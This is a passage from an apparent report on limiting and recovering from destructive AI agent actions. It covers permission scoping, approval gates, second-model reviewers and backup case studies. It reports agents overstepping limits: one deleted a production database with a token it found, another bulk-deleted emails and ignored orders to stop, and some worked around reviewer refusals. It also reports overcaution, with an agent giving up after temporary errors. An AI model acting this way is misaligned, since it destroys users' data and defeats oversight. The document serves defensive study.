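Labels alone halved the number of early switches, but the agent usually tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one. The original measure doesn't count these later switches, even though a second call to an ordinary tool would have succeeded, so it understates how often agents use more power than they need. Kimi K2.5, for example, switched early in 18.0% of scenarios but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

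The labels reduced early switches because they described the tools' privileges. When the researchers labelled the tools with their response times instead, no model made significantly fewer early switches, and two made significantly more.

Both studies used simulated tools, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Even a low rate would not be enough protection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the original study, yet Claude Opus 4.6, from the same generation, deleted the PocketOS database after running into a credential problem. Labels and instructions are worth having because they take little effort to add, but the agent can ignore them, so they can't replace limits that the platform enforces.

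### Permissions fitted to each task

An agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, so one way to limit damage is to issue only the permissions each task requires. Noyan (2026) tested this approach in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. Before the agent starts, a small language model reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the agent will need, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The agent receives a predicted permission only if its department's role also allows it. Because the prediction depends only on the task description, nothing the agent writes later can widen its access.

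Noyan used 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with six departments, 500 to train the model and 100 to test it. Each of the 15 permissions counted for one to three points depending on how dangerous it was, so an agent with all of them had 31 points of access. Compared with granting every permission, role limits alone removed 27.9% of the points, and role limits plus the task prediction removed 84.4%. Role limits are a fairer baseline, since few companies would give every agent every permission, and the prediction removed 78.3% of the access that the roles had left in place.

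These percentages also rise when the system removes a permission that the task needs, so a system that denied everything would score 100%. At the setting Noyan recommends, the prediction alone left the agent with about 4.9 points on average, about 0.5 of them unnecessary. But it removed at least one necessary permission in 21 of the 100 tasks, and adding the role limits raised this to 23. With so few test tasks, the true rate for the prediction alone could be from about 14% to 30%.

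Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, which means that about nine in ten of the permissions it grants are needed. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model given six examples instead of special training, denied needed permissions in 11% of tasks but left nearly twice as much unnecessary access at the same settings.

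Noyan also tried fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and contacting outside web addresses. The rules made no difference while the prediction was working. Without it, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the access in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one of the two permissions, but lost it because the department's role also included the other. A rule that applied only when an agent tried to use both would avoid nearly all of these failures, but Noyan hasn't tested one.

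All the test tasks were legitimate, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an attacker plants an instruction in the task description and the model grants too much access. The combination rules were also designed to prevent leaks. The experiment is good evidence that software can estimate what access an office task needs, but only indirect evidence about how many deletions this would prevent.

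### Would these limits have saved the PocketOS database?

The PocketOS agent used a token it found in an unrelated file instead of one the company had issued for its task. Several of the limits apply only to issued credentials, so they would not have prevented the deletion. For example, even if the agent had had its own identity and read-only access, Railway would still have accepted the token it found. The table shows the deletion step by step.

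| Step | Limit | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the file that contains the token | A sandbox that blocks reading outside the project folder | Yes, if the file was outside that folder |
| The agent tries to use the token | A token that expires after the work it was made for | Yes, if that work was already finished |
| The request leaves the developer's computer | A sandbox without network access | Yes, unless the developer had allowed connections to Railway |
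| Railway checks what the token permits | A token that can only change web domains | Yes |
| Railway applies the command to production | A token that works only in staging | Yes, but it could not have changed production domains |
| The backups disappear from the customer's view | A separate permission for deleting backups | No, but recent data would have remained available |

A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Crane needed the token to manage web domains, presumably those of the live service. Railway's narrowest ordinary token, limited to the production environment, could have done that, but it might also have been able to delete the production volume. Only a token limited by type of operation, which is what Crane wanted, would have let him manage the domains and blocked the deletion. Abdelwahab mentions such permissions only for third-party apps that connect through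 a user's login.

The network restriction works against any token the agent might find. But PocketOS's staging environment seems to have used Railway too, so a developer could easily have put Railway on the list of allowed sites. An agent that meets one barrier may also look for a way around it, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in OpenAI's test. It would therefore be safer to also remove old credentials from developers' machines. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. A regular search for forgotten credentials might have found it, and would have been much less work than rebuilding the company's permissions.

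### What the limits cost

The most obvious drawback of limiting permissions is interrupted work. If a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a day and 21% of them lack a necessary permission, as in Noyan's test, 2,100 tasks a day will fail or need help. If each takes a person three minutes to fix, the fixes will take 105 hours of staff time a day. Time saved elsewhere might offset this, but a department that adopted agents to reduce its workload would probably object.

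An agent can also be too cautious within its limits. In the October experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished only 19.9% of the tasks without extra instructions. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three temporary errors and reported that it could not continue. This is far less harmful than deleting a database, but a user who sees it repeatedly may give the agent more powerful tools when an instruction to try again would often have been enough.

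The limits also take work to manage. Noyan's model would need retraining when company policy changes. Some of the permissions are also too broad. The permission to read databases accounted for 25% of all unnecessary grants, partly because it covers both harmless and sensitive data. Splitting it would make the limits more precise but give administrators more permissions to maintain. Parisel's model requires a map of the company's systems, a sensitivity label for each part and a documented reason for the threshold.

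A small business like PocketOS is unlikely to do much of this work, so it depends on its provider's defaults. Railway's Guardrails feature let administrators disable certain actions for other team members. At the time of Abdelwahab's post, it covered only public web addresses and a type of public network connection, not deletions.

These inconveniences create pressure to grant full access. Parkinson and colleagues expect users who face repeated requests to approve broad increases just to get on with their work. A strict limit can then protect less than a moderate one:

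share of dangerous actions blocked = share of users who keep the limit on × share it blocks when on

A strict sandbox can block fewer dangerous actions overall than a looser one if more users turn it off. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict sandbox would block 95% of dangerous actions but 40% of users turn it off, while a looser one would block 80% and only 5% turn it off. If both groups of users are otherwise alike, the strict sandbox blocks 57% of dangerous actions overall and the looser one blocks 76%. This is an argument for Codex's list of allowed sites, since a user who needs one download doesn't have to open the whole network.

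### Access that changes during a task

Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can gain extra ones during a task, within bounds set by its owner. Each extra permission expires, for example after at most 60 minutes for read access and 20 minutes for write access. Extra permissions also use up a budget that refills slowly, and when the budget is empty, the agent loses all of them. Some operations and combinations are forbidden regardless of the budget.

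The agent sees the price of a permission before asking for it. The total cost per minute is:

cost = s × Σ(h × w)

Here w is the power of each borrowed permission, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The factor s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. In the main example, an agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. The basic price is multiplied by 1.5 if the agent has one of the three and by 3 if it has two, and the agent can't get the third.

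Suppose an agent that already reads public comments, which count as untrusted input, has to repair a failing build. Read access to the code uses 1.5 units of its budget a minute. If the agent spends 14 minutes finding the fault with read access alone, adds write access for six minutes to fix it and then returns both permissions, it uses 93 units. Holding both permissions for the full 20 minutes would use 240. An agent trying to save its budget would therefore hold write access for six minutes instead of 20.

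Shorter access helps prevent data loss mainly by giving the agent fewer opportunities to make a mistake. It doesn't slow a deletion. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits how much access an agent holds, not the harm it can do with that access. They recommend banning any permission whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring individual approval for it, and their example bans deletion altogether. That ban would protect a database better than the prices would.

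The proposal also works only if every credential the agent can use passes through the program that issues the loans. A forgotten token works without a loan, so a company would have to find and cancel its old tokens before it could rely on the system, which may be harder than installing it.

The figures in the example come from a short simulation with values chosen for illustration, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well the system would work in practice. Their October experiment found that agents do respond when they can see how powerful a tool is, though many only delay using it. The experiment didn't include a budget that could run out, so it is still unclear whether a budget would change the agents' choices or just leave more tasks unfinished. It is also unclear how well Noyan's system would work in practice, because the published test didn't involve a working company. A trial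 over several months could measure how many real tasks the limits interrupt and how often employees turn them off.

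## Does asking a person to approve risky actions work?

Asking for approval can stop a destructive action, but only if the software waits for an answer and the person understands the request. People often approve requests they don't understand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it. Approval works best when it is reserved for a few irreversible actions that can be delayed. For other actions, Claude Code and Codex can now ask a second AI model instead of a person.

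### Instructions and gates

A user can tell an agent to ask before it deletes anything, but this works only if the instruction is still in the model's input when it is about to delete something and the model applies it correctly. An approval gate is built into the harness or the platform. It holds the model's tool call until someone approves it, so it works even if the model has lost the instruction.

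Summer Yue, the Meta safety director whose agent deleted her emails, had relied only on an instruction to make it wait for her approval. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and told it not to act until she said so. By her account, the size of the inbox triggered compaction, in which the agent replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Yue wrote that her instruction got lost in this step.

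The agent began deleting emails in bulk and kept going after she told it to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was working on and ended its processes. Reports differ on how much it deleted. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of her emails, Axios' *7 danger moments that show AI's darker side* reports that it deleted all of them, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them.

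Yue wasn't sure of the whole explanation. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. She had also tried the routine for weeks on a small test inbox, and called trusting it with her real one a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Fortune). A test with short sessions can't reveal a fault that appears only when a session gets long enough for compaction.

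Ending the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model. The agent then apologised and saved a rule to its memory requiring explicit approval before it acted, which is another written instruction. A gate on deletions would have protected the inbox. Read-only access would have too, and it would have been enough for the task because Yue wanted only suggestions.

Developers rely on written rules in the same way. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) studied 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers give Claude Code standing instructions. Of the 870 security rules it found, only about 4% to 16% had a matching control built into Claude Code, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, Claude Code can block a specific command, but it has no built-in control that can check whether a file contains a password before the agent publishes it. Nothing in the file shows a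 developer which of these rules the software could enforce. The study's method missed about a third of the rules in the files, and it counted available controls whether or not the developer had switched them on.

Written instructions still reduce the risk, as OpenAI's confirmation policy did in its simulated workplaces. In *DelegationBench* (2026), agents exceeded their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they asked the user first. Agents that ask may be more careful in general, though, so asking may not explain the whole difference.

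### How people answer permission requests

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them because there are so many. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August it reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

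The experiment with paid testers is better evidence because Anthropic knew which command was dangerous. The testers were doing coding work and didn't know what the study was measuring. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue made a large difference, but most testers missed the command even when fresh. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers guarding a live database may do better.

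Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle these requests. They interviewed 18 people and then ran a survey, in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of their habits:

| Habit | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
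| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely | 76.6% |

These habits are self-reported, so the true share of people who have become less careful is probably higher. The extra attention to deletions is an encouraging sign for preventing data loss, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. But that attention tends to lapse under pressure. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, said they read nothing and tested the result afterwards. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

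Fatigue can't fully explain the results of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the experiment with a simulated day of 18 actions. Its 113 participants worked outside the software industry, and the requests described each action in plain language. Participants who had to decide on every action took an average of about eight seconds for each. They approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the day's tasks, and in 12 of 34 cases they approved the unrequested, permanent deletion of an old work timesheet.

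In another group, a model approved some actions itself and referred the others to the participant. It stopped all seven overreaching actions and referred them to participants, who approved 46% of them. A third group set rules in advance for deletions, spending, messages and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the software stopped to ask them about.

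One objection is that users are entitled to approve something they didn't request, and a participant may have been glad to be rid of an old timesheet. That is a fair point about a timesheet in a simulation, but it is less persuasive for a database, because people other than the one who clicks "approve" may need the data.

Some people avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic, and almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of those rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything.

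### Review by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these requests with a review by another model. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the folder, go to the reviewer before they run. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so Anthropic expects that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, which keeps out instructions that an attacker may have planted there. Without those results, however, it may not have enough information to tell whether a server the agent is trying to delete is the one the user meant.

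The review has two stages. A quick check errs towards blocking and flags 8.5% of safe actions. The model then reasons about the flagged actions and releases most of them, which lowers the share of safe actions blocked to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

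When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. At Anthropic, auto mode once stopped an agent that was about to end processes across roughly 2,000 groups of containers and delete training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August.

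With Auto-review, Codex acts freely inside its sandbox, and a separate agent reviews its requests to do something outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests, which would take six hours at a careful 30 seconds each.

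Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so it can't stop an agent from deleting a project folder there. It also reviews nothing if the user gives Codex full access, as in the most common cases behind the July 2026 deletions. Trębacz and colleagues add that it doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless. An agent may also try to get around a refusal. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

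### How often the reviewing model is wrong

The published error rates vary enormously with the test:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions missed | Safe or authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Real actions by Anthropic's staff, March | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code | Commands shown to the paid testers, August | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Codex | OpenAI's invented cases of overreach, April | 9.7% | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
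| Claude Code | Unclear tasks, November | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Codex | Unclear tasks, November | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |

The 17% figure comes from a small number of cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research. Apollo's invented attacks got past the reviewer 12% of the time before the changes and 7% afterwards.

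The November results come from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests often left out a limit the researchers intended. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent was supposed to delete only the user's own. The reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions about as often as authorised ones, so there was no good evidence that they could tell the two apart.

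A person would have struggled too, because in 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned. *SteerBench-Work* makes a similar point about an earlier study that used the same tasks. Where permission is unclear, blocking a safe action may be the defensible choice.

Stating the limits helped far more than using a stronger model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, the share of out-of-scope actions missed fell to 8% for Claude Code and to between 20% and 26% for Codex, and both blocked no more than 3% of authorised actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with these limits, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Users may prevent more damage by spending a minute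 writing down the limits than by spending it answering approval requests.

In Anthropic's comparison, auto mode's reviewing model caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that testers approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

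Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because people may choose different modes for different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision, although it did publish the unflattering 17% figure.

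### When approval is worth the interruption

Whether a request deserves a person's time can be written as a simple comparison. It does if:

p × c × L > t

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, c is the chance that the person catches a harmful action, L is the time to repair the damage, and t is the time to review the request. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a person catches half of the harmful ones. If repairs would take 100 hours, each review saves three minutes on average, so a 30-second review is worthwhile. If repairs would take one hour, each review saves less than two seconds on average.

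The comparison also shows why constant requests do harm. Each request takes time and probably lowers c for later requests, as it did for Anthropic's testers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The rules need care, since no person reviews an action wrongly classed as low-risk.

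A request also has to show what the action will do. Most people would have approved the test run that led to the loss of Bruno Lemos's database, because a request to run tests looks harmless. At PocketOS, a request that gave only the volume's identifier might have misled a person too. A better request would have named the live system and warned that the backups might be lost with it. Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests should show whether an action can be undone and how.

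An approval gate holds back a nine-second deletion until a person has decided, however long that takes. Someone who is only watching the agent, as Yue was, would have nine seconds to notice and react. But some actions can't wait for an answer, such as the automatic protection of a failing power grid.

Deleting a production database, closing a cloud account or removing old backups can nearly always wait an hour, and most companies rarely do these things, so they are good cases for requiring approval, preferably from someone who knows the system and isn't in a hurry to finish the task. People may also judge a whole plan better than a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step, because they may reject a plan when they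 dislike its design.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its own experiment shows that approving requests without careful review wouldn't be enough. Neither that experiment nor the simulated day tested how well people judge a rare, clearly described request about a system they are responsible for, the kind of request for which approval should work best.

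## Can the damage be undone?

The owner of deleted data can recover it if a good copy survives somewhere the deletion didn't reach and someone can restore that copy before the interruption does lasting harm. In 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts code, had several kinds of backup but found when it needed them that most were missing or unusable. Backups can't restore some things, such as the secrecy of a leaked customer list or a month of lost public service.

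### Recovery point and recovery time

Restoring the newest usable copy returns the data to an earlier moment, called the recovery point. Everyone loses the work they did after that moment. The recovery time is how long the service stays down.

Suppose a company copies its database every T hours, and a failure comes at a random moment between two copies:

average loss = T / 2, and the worst case is nearly T

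With daily backups, the company loses 12 hours of work on average and nearly 24 at worst. Hourly backups reduce this to 30 minutes on average and just under an hour at worst.

That assumes the latest backup worked. If each backup fails unnoticed with probability f, independently of the others, the company sometimes has to go back further:

average loss = T / 2 + T × f / (1 − f)

If backups run daily and 10% of them fail independently, the average loss rises only from 12 hours of data to 14.7. But backups often fail for a shared reason, such as a wrong setting, and then every backup since the setting changed is missing.

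Recovery time includes noticing the loss, finding a copy, getting access to it, moving it and checking the result. At PocketOS, the restoration took 30 minutes, but the founder needed two days to reach someone who could start it.

### What makes a deletion recoverable

Soft delete hides data for a set period before erasing it. It is the most convenient protection against an honest mistake, because the owner loses no recent work and nobody has to look for a backup. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that its 48-hour delay now also covers volumes deleted through its API. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups, so they should no longer disappear from the customer's view along with the volume.

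If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, a two-day delay before permanent deletion will already have run out. Customers would complain about a missing booking system well before then, but an archive could be gone for months before anyone tried to open it.

Railway's delay also covers only deletion of the volume, not deletion of data inside the database on it. In a Railway user forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted the contents of a live database for a children's science education business asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS got. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards apply when someone deletes the volume itself. An agent with an ordinary database password could cause the same loss without triggering the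 48-hour delay.

With point-in-time recovery, the platform keeps a continuous record of changes as well as periodic copies, so the owner can return the database to the moment just before the mistake. Railway offers this for one common type of database, but the owner has to switch it on beforehand.

An unalterable copy is one that the storage system prevents anyone from changing or deleting until a fixed date. In the strictest versions, even the account's administrator can't shorten the period, so an agent that finds the administrator's password can't destroy the copy either. This is a stronger defence against deliberate sabotage than soft delete, which may let a user with enough authority erase the hidden data early. The owner pays to store every locked copy until its lock expires, including any made by mistake. Railway lets users lock a backup against deletion, but a lock helps much less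 if the same login can remove it.

Organizations can also keep backups in a separate account, with credentials that the agent can't reach. Australia's financial regulator recommended this to banks and pension funds in 2024, telling them that no single account or person should be able to delete both the live data and the backup, according to iTnews' *APRA presses banks, funds to check backup storage and deletion controls*. Removing an agent's right to delete backups provides some of this protection, but a separate account also protects against an engineer's stolen or borrowed login.

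A copy with another provider also protects against the original provider's own mistakes. Railway depends on Google Cloud, which blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026 and took Railway offline, according to a note added to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) when the article was republished. A Railway customer with a copy elsewhere could at least have begun rebuilding.

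These copies are of little use if nobody knows how to restore them. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a Railway user reported deleting the wrong volume in July 2026, reattaching it within the 48-hour window and still being unable to read the files. The volume held only development data. Restoring a backup on Railway also removes all newer backups, so a person who picks the wrong date in a hurry may lose a better copy.

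Rehearsals find such problems, but realistic rehearsals interrupt the service. State-owned Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power cuts the power to its headquarters without warning to practise switching to its recovery centre, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). A company official told the committee that such drills depend on the organisation's head being willing to accept the interruption.

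### GitLab, 2017: backups that didn't work

On the evening of 31 January 2017, GitLab's standby database had fallen behind its main one, and engineers were trying to copy the data across again. One of them meant to empty the standby's data folder but emptied the main database's instead. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone. The standby could not take over because engineers had already wiped it.

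The team then looked for the daily backups but found the storage folder empty. The backup program was meant for an older version of the database, so it failed each time. It sent emails about the failures, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked a required signature. The cloud provider's disk snapshots could have helped, but GitLab had not switched them on for the database servers because it assumed its other backups were enough.

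An engineer had copied the live database to staging about six hours earlier, for an unrelated test. Without that copy, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of data. Copying it back took around 18 hours, mainly because staging used cheap, slow disks. GitLab permanently lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

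Nobody had tested GitLab's backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. GitLab decided to assign an owner, test restoration automatically and take hourly snapshots. It prioritized recovery over blocking dangerous commands because blocking one command leaves many other ways to lose data. That argument applies to agents too, since no list of forbidden commands can anticipate everything an agent might try. But an agent with access to both production and staging could also have deleted the copy that happened to survive, so GitLab's approach also needs copies the agent can't reach.

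### UniSuper, 2024: one deletion in two places

UniSuper is an Australian pension fund that managed more than A$135 billion for over 647,000 members. In May 2024 it lost a large part of its computer systems when Google's system deleted its private cloud. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google staff had left a field blank a year earlier, when they used an internal tool to set up the private cloud, and the tool gave it a one-year term by default. When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud without the warning that a customer's deletion request would have triggered.

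The fund had duplicate systems in two locations, but both belonged to the same private cloud, so one automatic action deleted both. Although UniSuper (2024) described the locations as two "geographies" and Google described them as two zones within one region, the distance between them did not affect the outcome.

UniSuper credited backups with another provider for minimising the data loss, and The Pragmatic Engineer wrote that without them the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google. But Google reported that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, were untouched and were "instrumental" in the recovery. iTnews amended its article after UniSuper and Google emphasised those backups. The case is therefore good evidence for keeping backups beyond the reach of whatever can delete the live system, but weaker evidence that they have to be with a different company.

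Even with good backups, recovery was slow. UniSuper first told members about the disruption on 2 May, let them log in again on 9 May and restored the last of its online services on 15 May. Engineers had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications, along with the network and security settings that connected them. Backing up only the data would have left most of that work to do.

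### South Korea, 2025: copies in the same room

On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire in a server room at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon, and 709 public systems stopped. Workers had been dismantling the batteries to move them away from the servers. Restoring every system took 95 days, The Korea Times reported in *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

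The systems destroyed included G-Drive, an online store that held 858 terabytes of officials' working files. Within a week, the government said the files would be hard to recover because they had no backup, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. An interior ministry source quoted in BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* said the store was too large to back up. Its size is a poor excuse, because copying 858 terabytes over a 10-gigabit connection would take about eight days, and later backups would only have to copy the changes.

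The same source said that the other 95 destroyed systems did have backups. State auditors later gave reason to doubt such backups, finding that 237 of the 709 systems kept the original and the backup in the same server room (김해솔, 2026, *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*). Only 54 had a disaster recovery system, meaning equipment elsewhere that could take over, and only seven of those proved useful. The files on G-Drive and a fire service data store were permanently lost.

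Poor planning also lengthened the outage. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the data centre had set no target recovery times, so its staff began with the most badly damaged rooms rather than the most important services. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore.

The committee's plan sorts public systems by how long people can do without them. The most important, such as the resident register, should be restored within an hour; essential public services within 3 to 12 hours; and important administrative systems within 1 to 5 days. Ordinary websites would get only an off-site backup. In October 2026 the government confirmed the one-hour goal for its most important systems (최, 2026, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*).

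Faster recovery is expensive. The plan budgeted 212 billion won for 13 systems that would run in two centres at once, and 94 billion won for 121 systems that would only have their stored data copied elsewhere. That is about 16.3 billion won per system for the first method and 0.8 billion for the second, although the systems differ in size.

Running in two centres also doesn't protect against a mistaken deletion, because the second centre would copy it. A government that prepared only for another fire could therefore pay for the most expensive protection and still lose its data to an agent. Under the committee's plan, even systems with disaster recovery need separate backups.

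| | GitLab, 2017 | UniSuper, 2024 | South Korea, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An engineer emptied the wrong folder | A blank field led to automatic deletion | A battery fire |
| Copies that didn't help | Failed daily backups and a wiped standby | The duplicate in a second location | Backups in the same room |
| What allowed recovery | A chance copy in staging | Backups outside the deleted private cloud | Surviving equipment and copies, but nothing for G-Drive |
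| Data lost | About six hours of changes | Little, according to the fund | All of G-Drive |
| Time to restore the service | About 18 hours | About two weeks | 95 days |

### Agents whose actions can be reversed

In all three cases, people had to work out what was missing and put it back. An agent's harness can prepare for this by recording the state of a system before each risky action, so that a person or program can restore it. These snapshots can take up little storage. Railway's, for example, use extra space only for data that has changed. But a snapshot helps after a deletion only if it wasn't deleted along with the original.

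In 2025, researchers at the University of Illinois and IBM tested this idea with STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. If a set of repair commands leaves the service in a worse state, STRATUS reverses the whole set and tries a different repair. On two collections of test problems, it fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Being able to undo a failed attempt may therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer, though STRATUS also differed from the earlier agents in other ways.

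The tests used deliberately introduced faults, and no real customers placed orders while the agents experimented. The method also requires that every command can be reliably reversed, which isn't true of permanent deletions. A harness could refuse those commands or turn them into soft deletes.

Some actions can only be offset by another action. An agent can cancel a hotel booking it made by mistake, but the hotel may keep the deposit. Database researchers described this approach in 1987 under the name "sagas", in which each step of a long process has another step that compensates for it. The owner still has to decide what counts as adequate compensation, and there may be none for a deleted photograph.

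People should be able to roll back changes without the agent's help, because an agent can be wrong about whether a rollback will work, as Replit's was.

### What a backup can't bring back

If an agent publishes customer records, the company can delete its own copy but not the ones other people have downloaded. It can reset any exposed passwords, but it can't replace exposed medical histories. It also can't reverse a sent email or payment without the cooperation of the recipient or the bank.

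Restoring an old copy can cause such actions to be repeated, because the database no longer contains a record of them. UniSuper warned members who had already requested a withdrawal on a form not to request it again online, since it might pay them twice. GitLab removes webhooks, the settings that make a system notify other services automatically, from its staging copy to prevent accidental messages, so its engineers had to recover them separately. They also skipped 100,000 record numbers so that new records wouldn't reuse the numbers of lost ones.

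Silent corruption is harder to recover from than an obvious deletion, because the backups also copy the wrong data. Railway's *Backups* lists three schedules, with daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. Suppose a company uses all three, and an agent starts writing false prices into its database. If someone notices after ten days, every daily copy contains false prices. The newest clean weekly copy may be up to seven days older than the first error, so restoring it would discard 10 to 17 days of work. If nobody notices for more than 89 days, no clean copy remains.

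The company could instead compare the old copy with the current database and repair only the prices. That preserves everyone else's work, but only if the company can tell which changes the agent made. A separate login for the agent makes this much easier.

A backup also can't give people back the hours they went without a service. A commission from South Korea's auditors put the total cost of the Daejeon fire at 351.1 billion won. 김해솔 attributes 101.7 billion of this to direct damage, such as buildings and equipment, and 249.4 billion to indirect losses, including lost files, officials' reduced productivity and citizens' wasted time. At a hospital, an outage of a few hours could do worse harm if doctors couldn't see which drugs a patient was allergic to.

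A copy of the controller's settings still helps with physical equipment, because an engineer can compare it with the current settings and load it into a replacement. But the owner has to get the replacement first, and a large transformer can take many months to arrive.

### Working without the system

An organisation that can keep its most important work going by hand has more time to recover. South Korea's disease control agency did this when the Daejeon fire shut down its reporting system for a month. Doctors and local health centres reported the most dangerous diseases through an existing telephone hotline. For less urgent ones, the agency built online forms within 24 hours using a commercial survey service, and asked only for essential details such as the disease, the patient's age range and the date.

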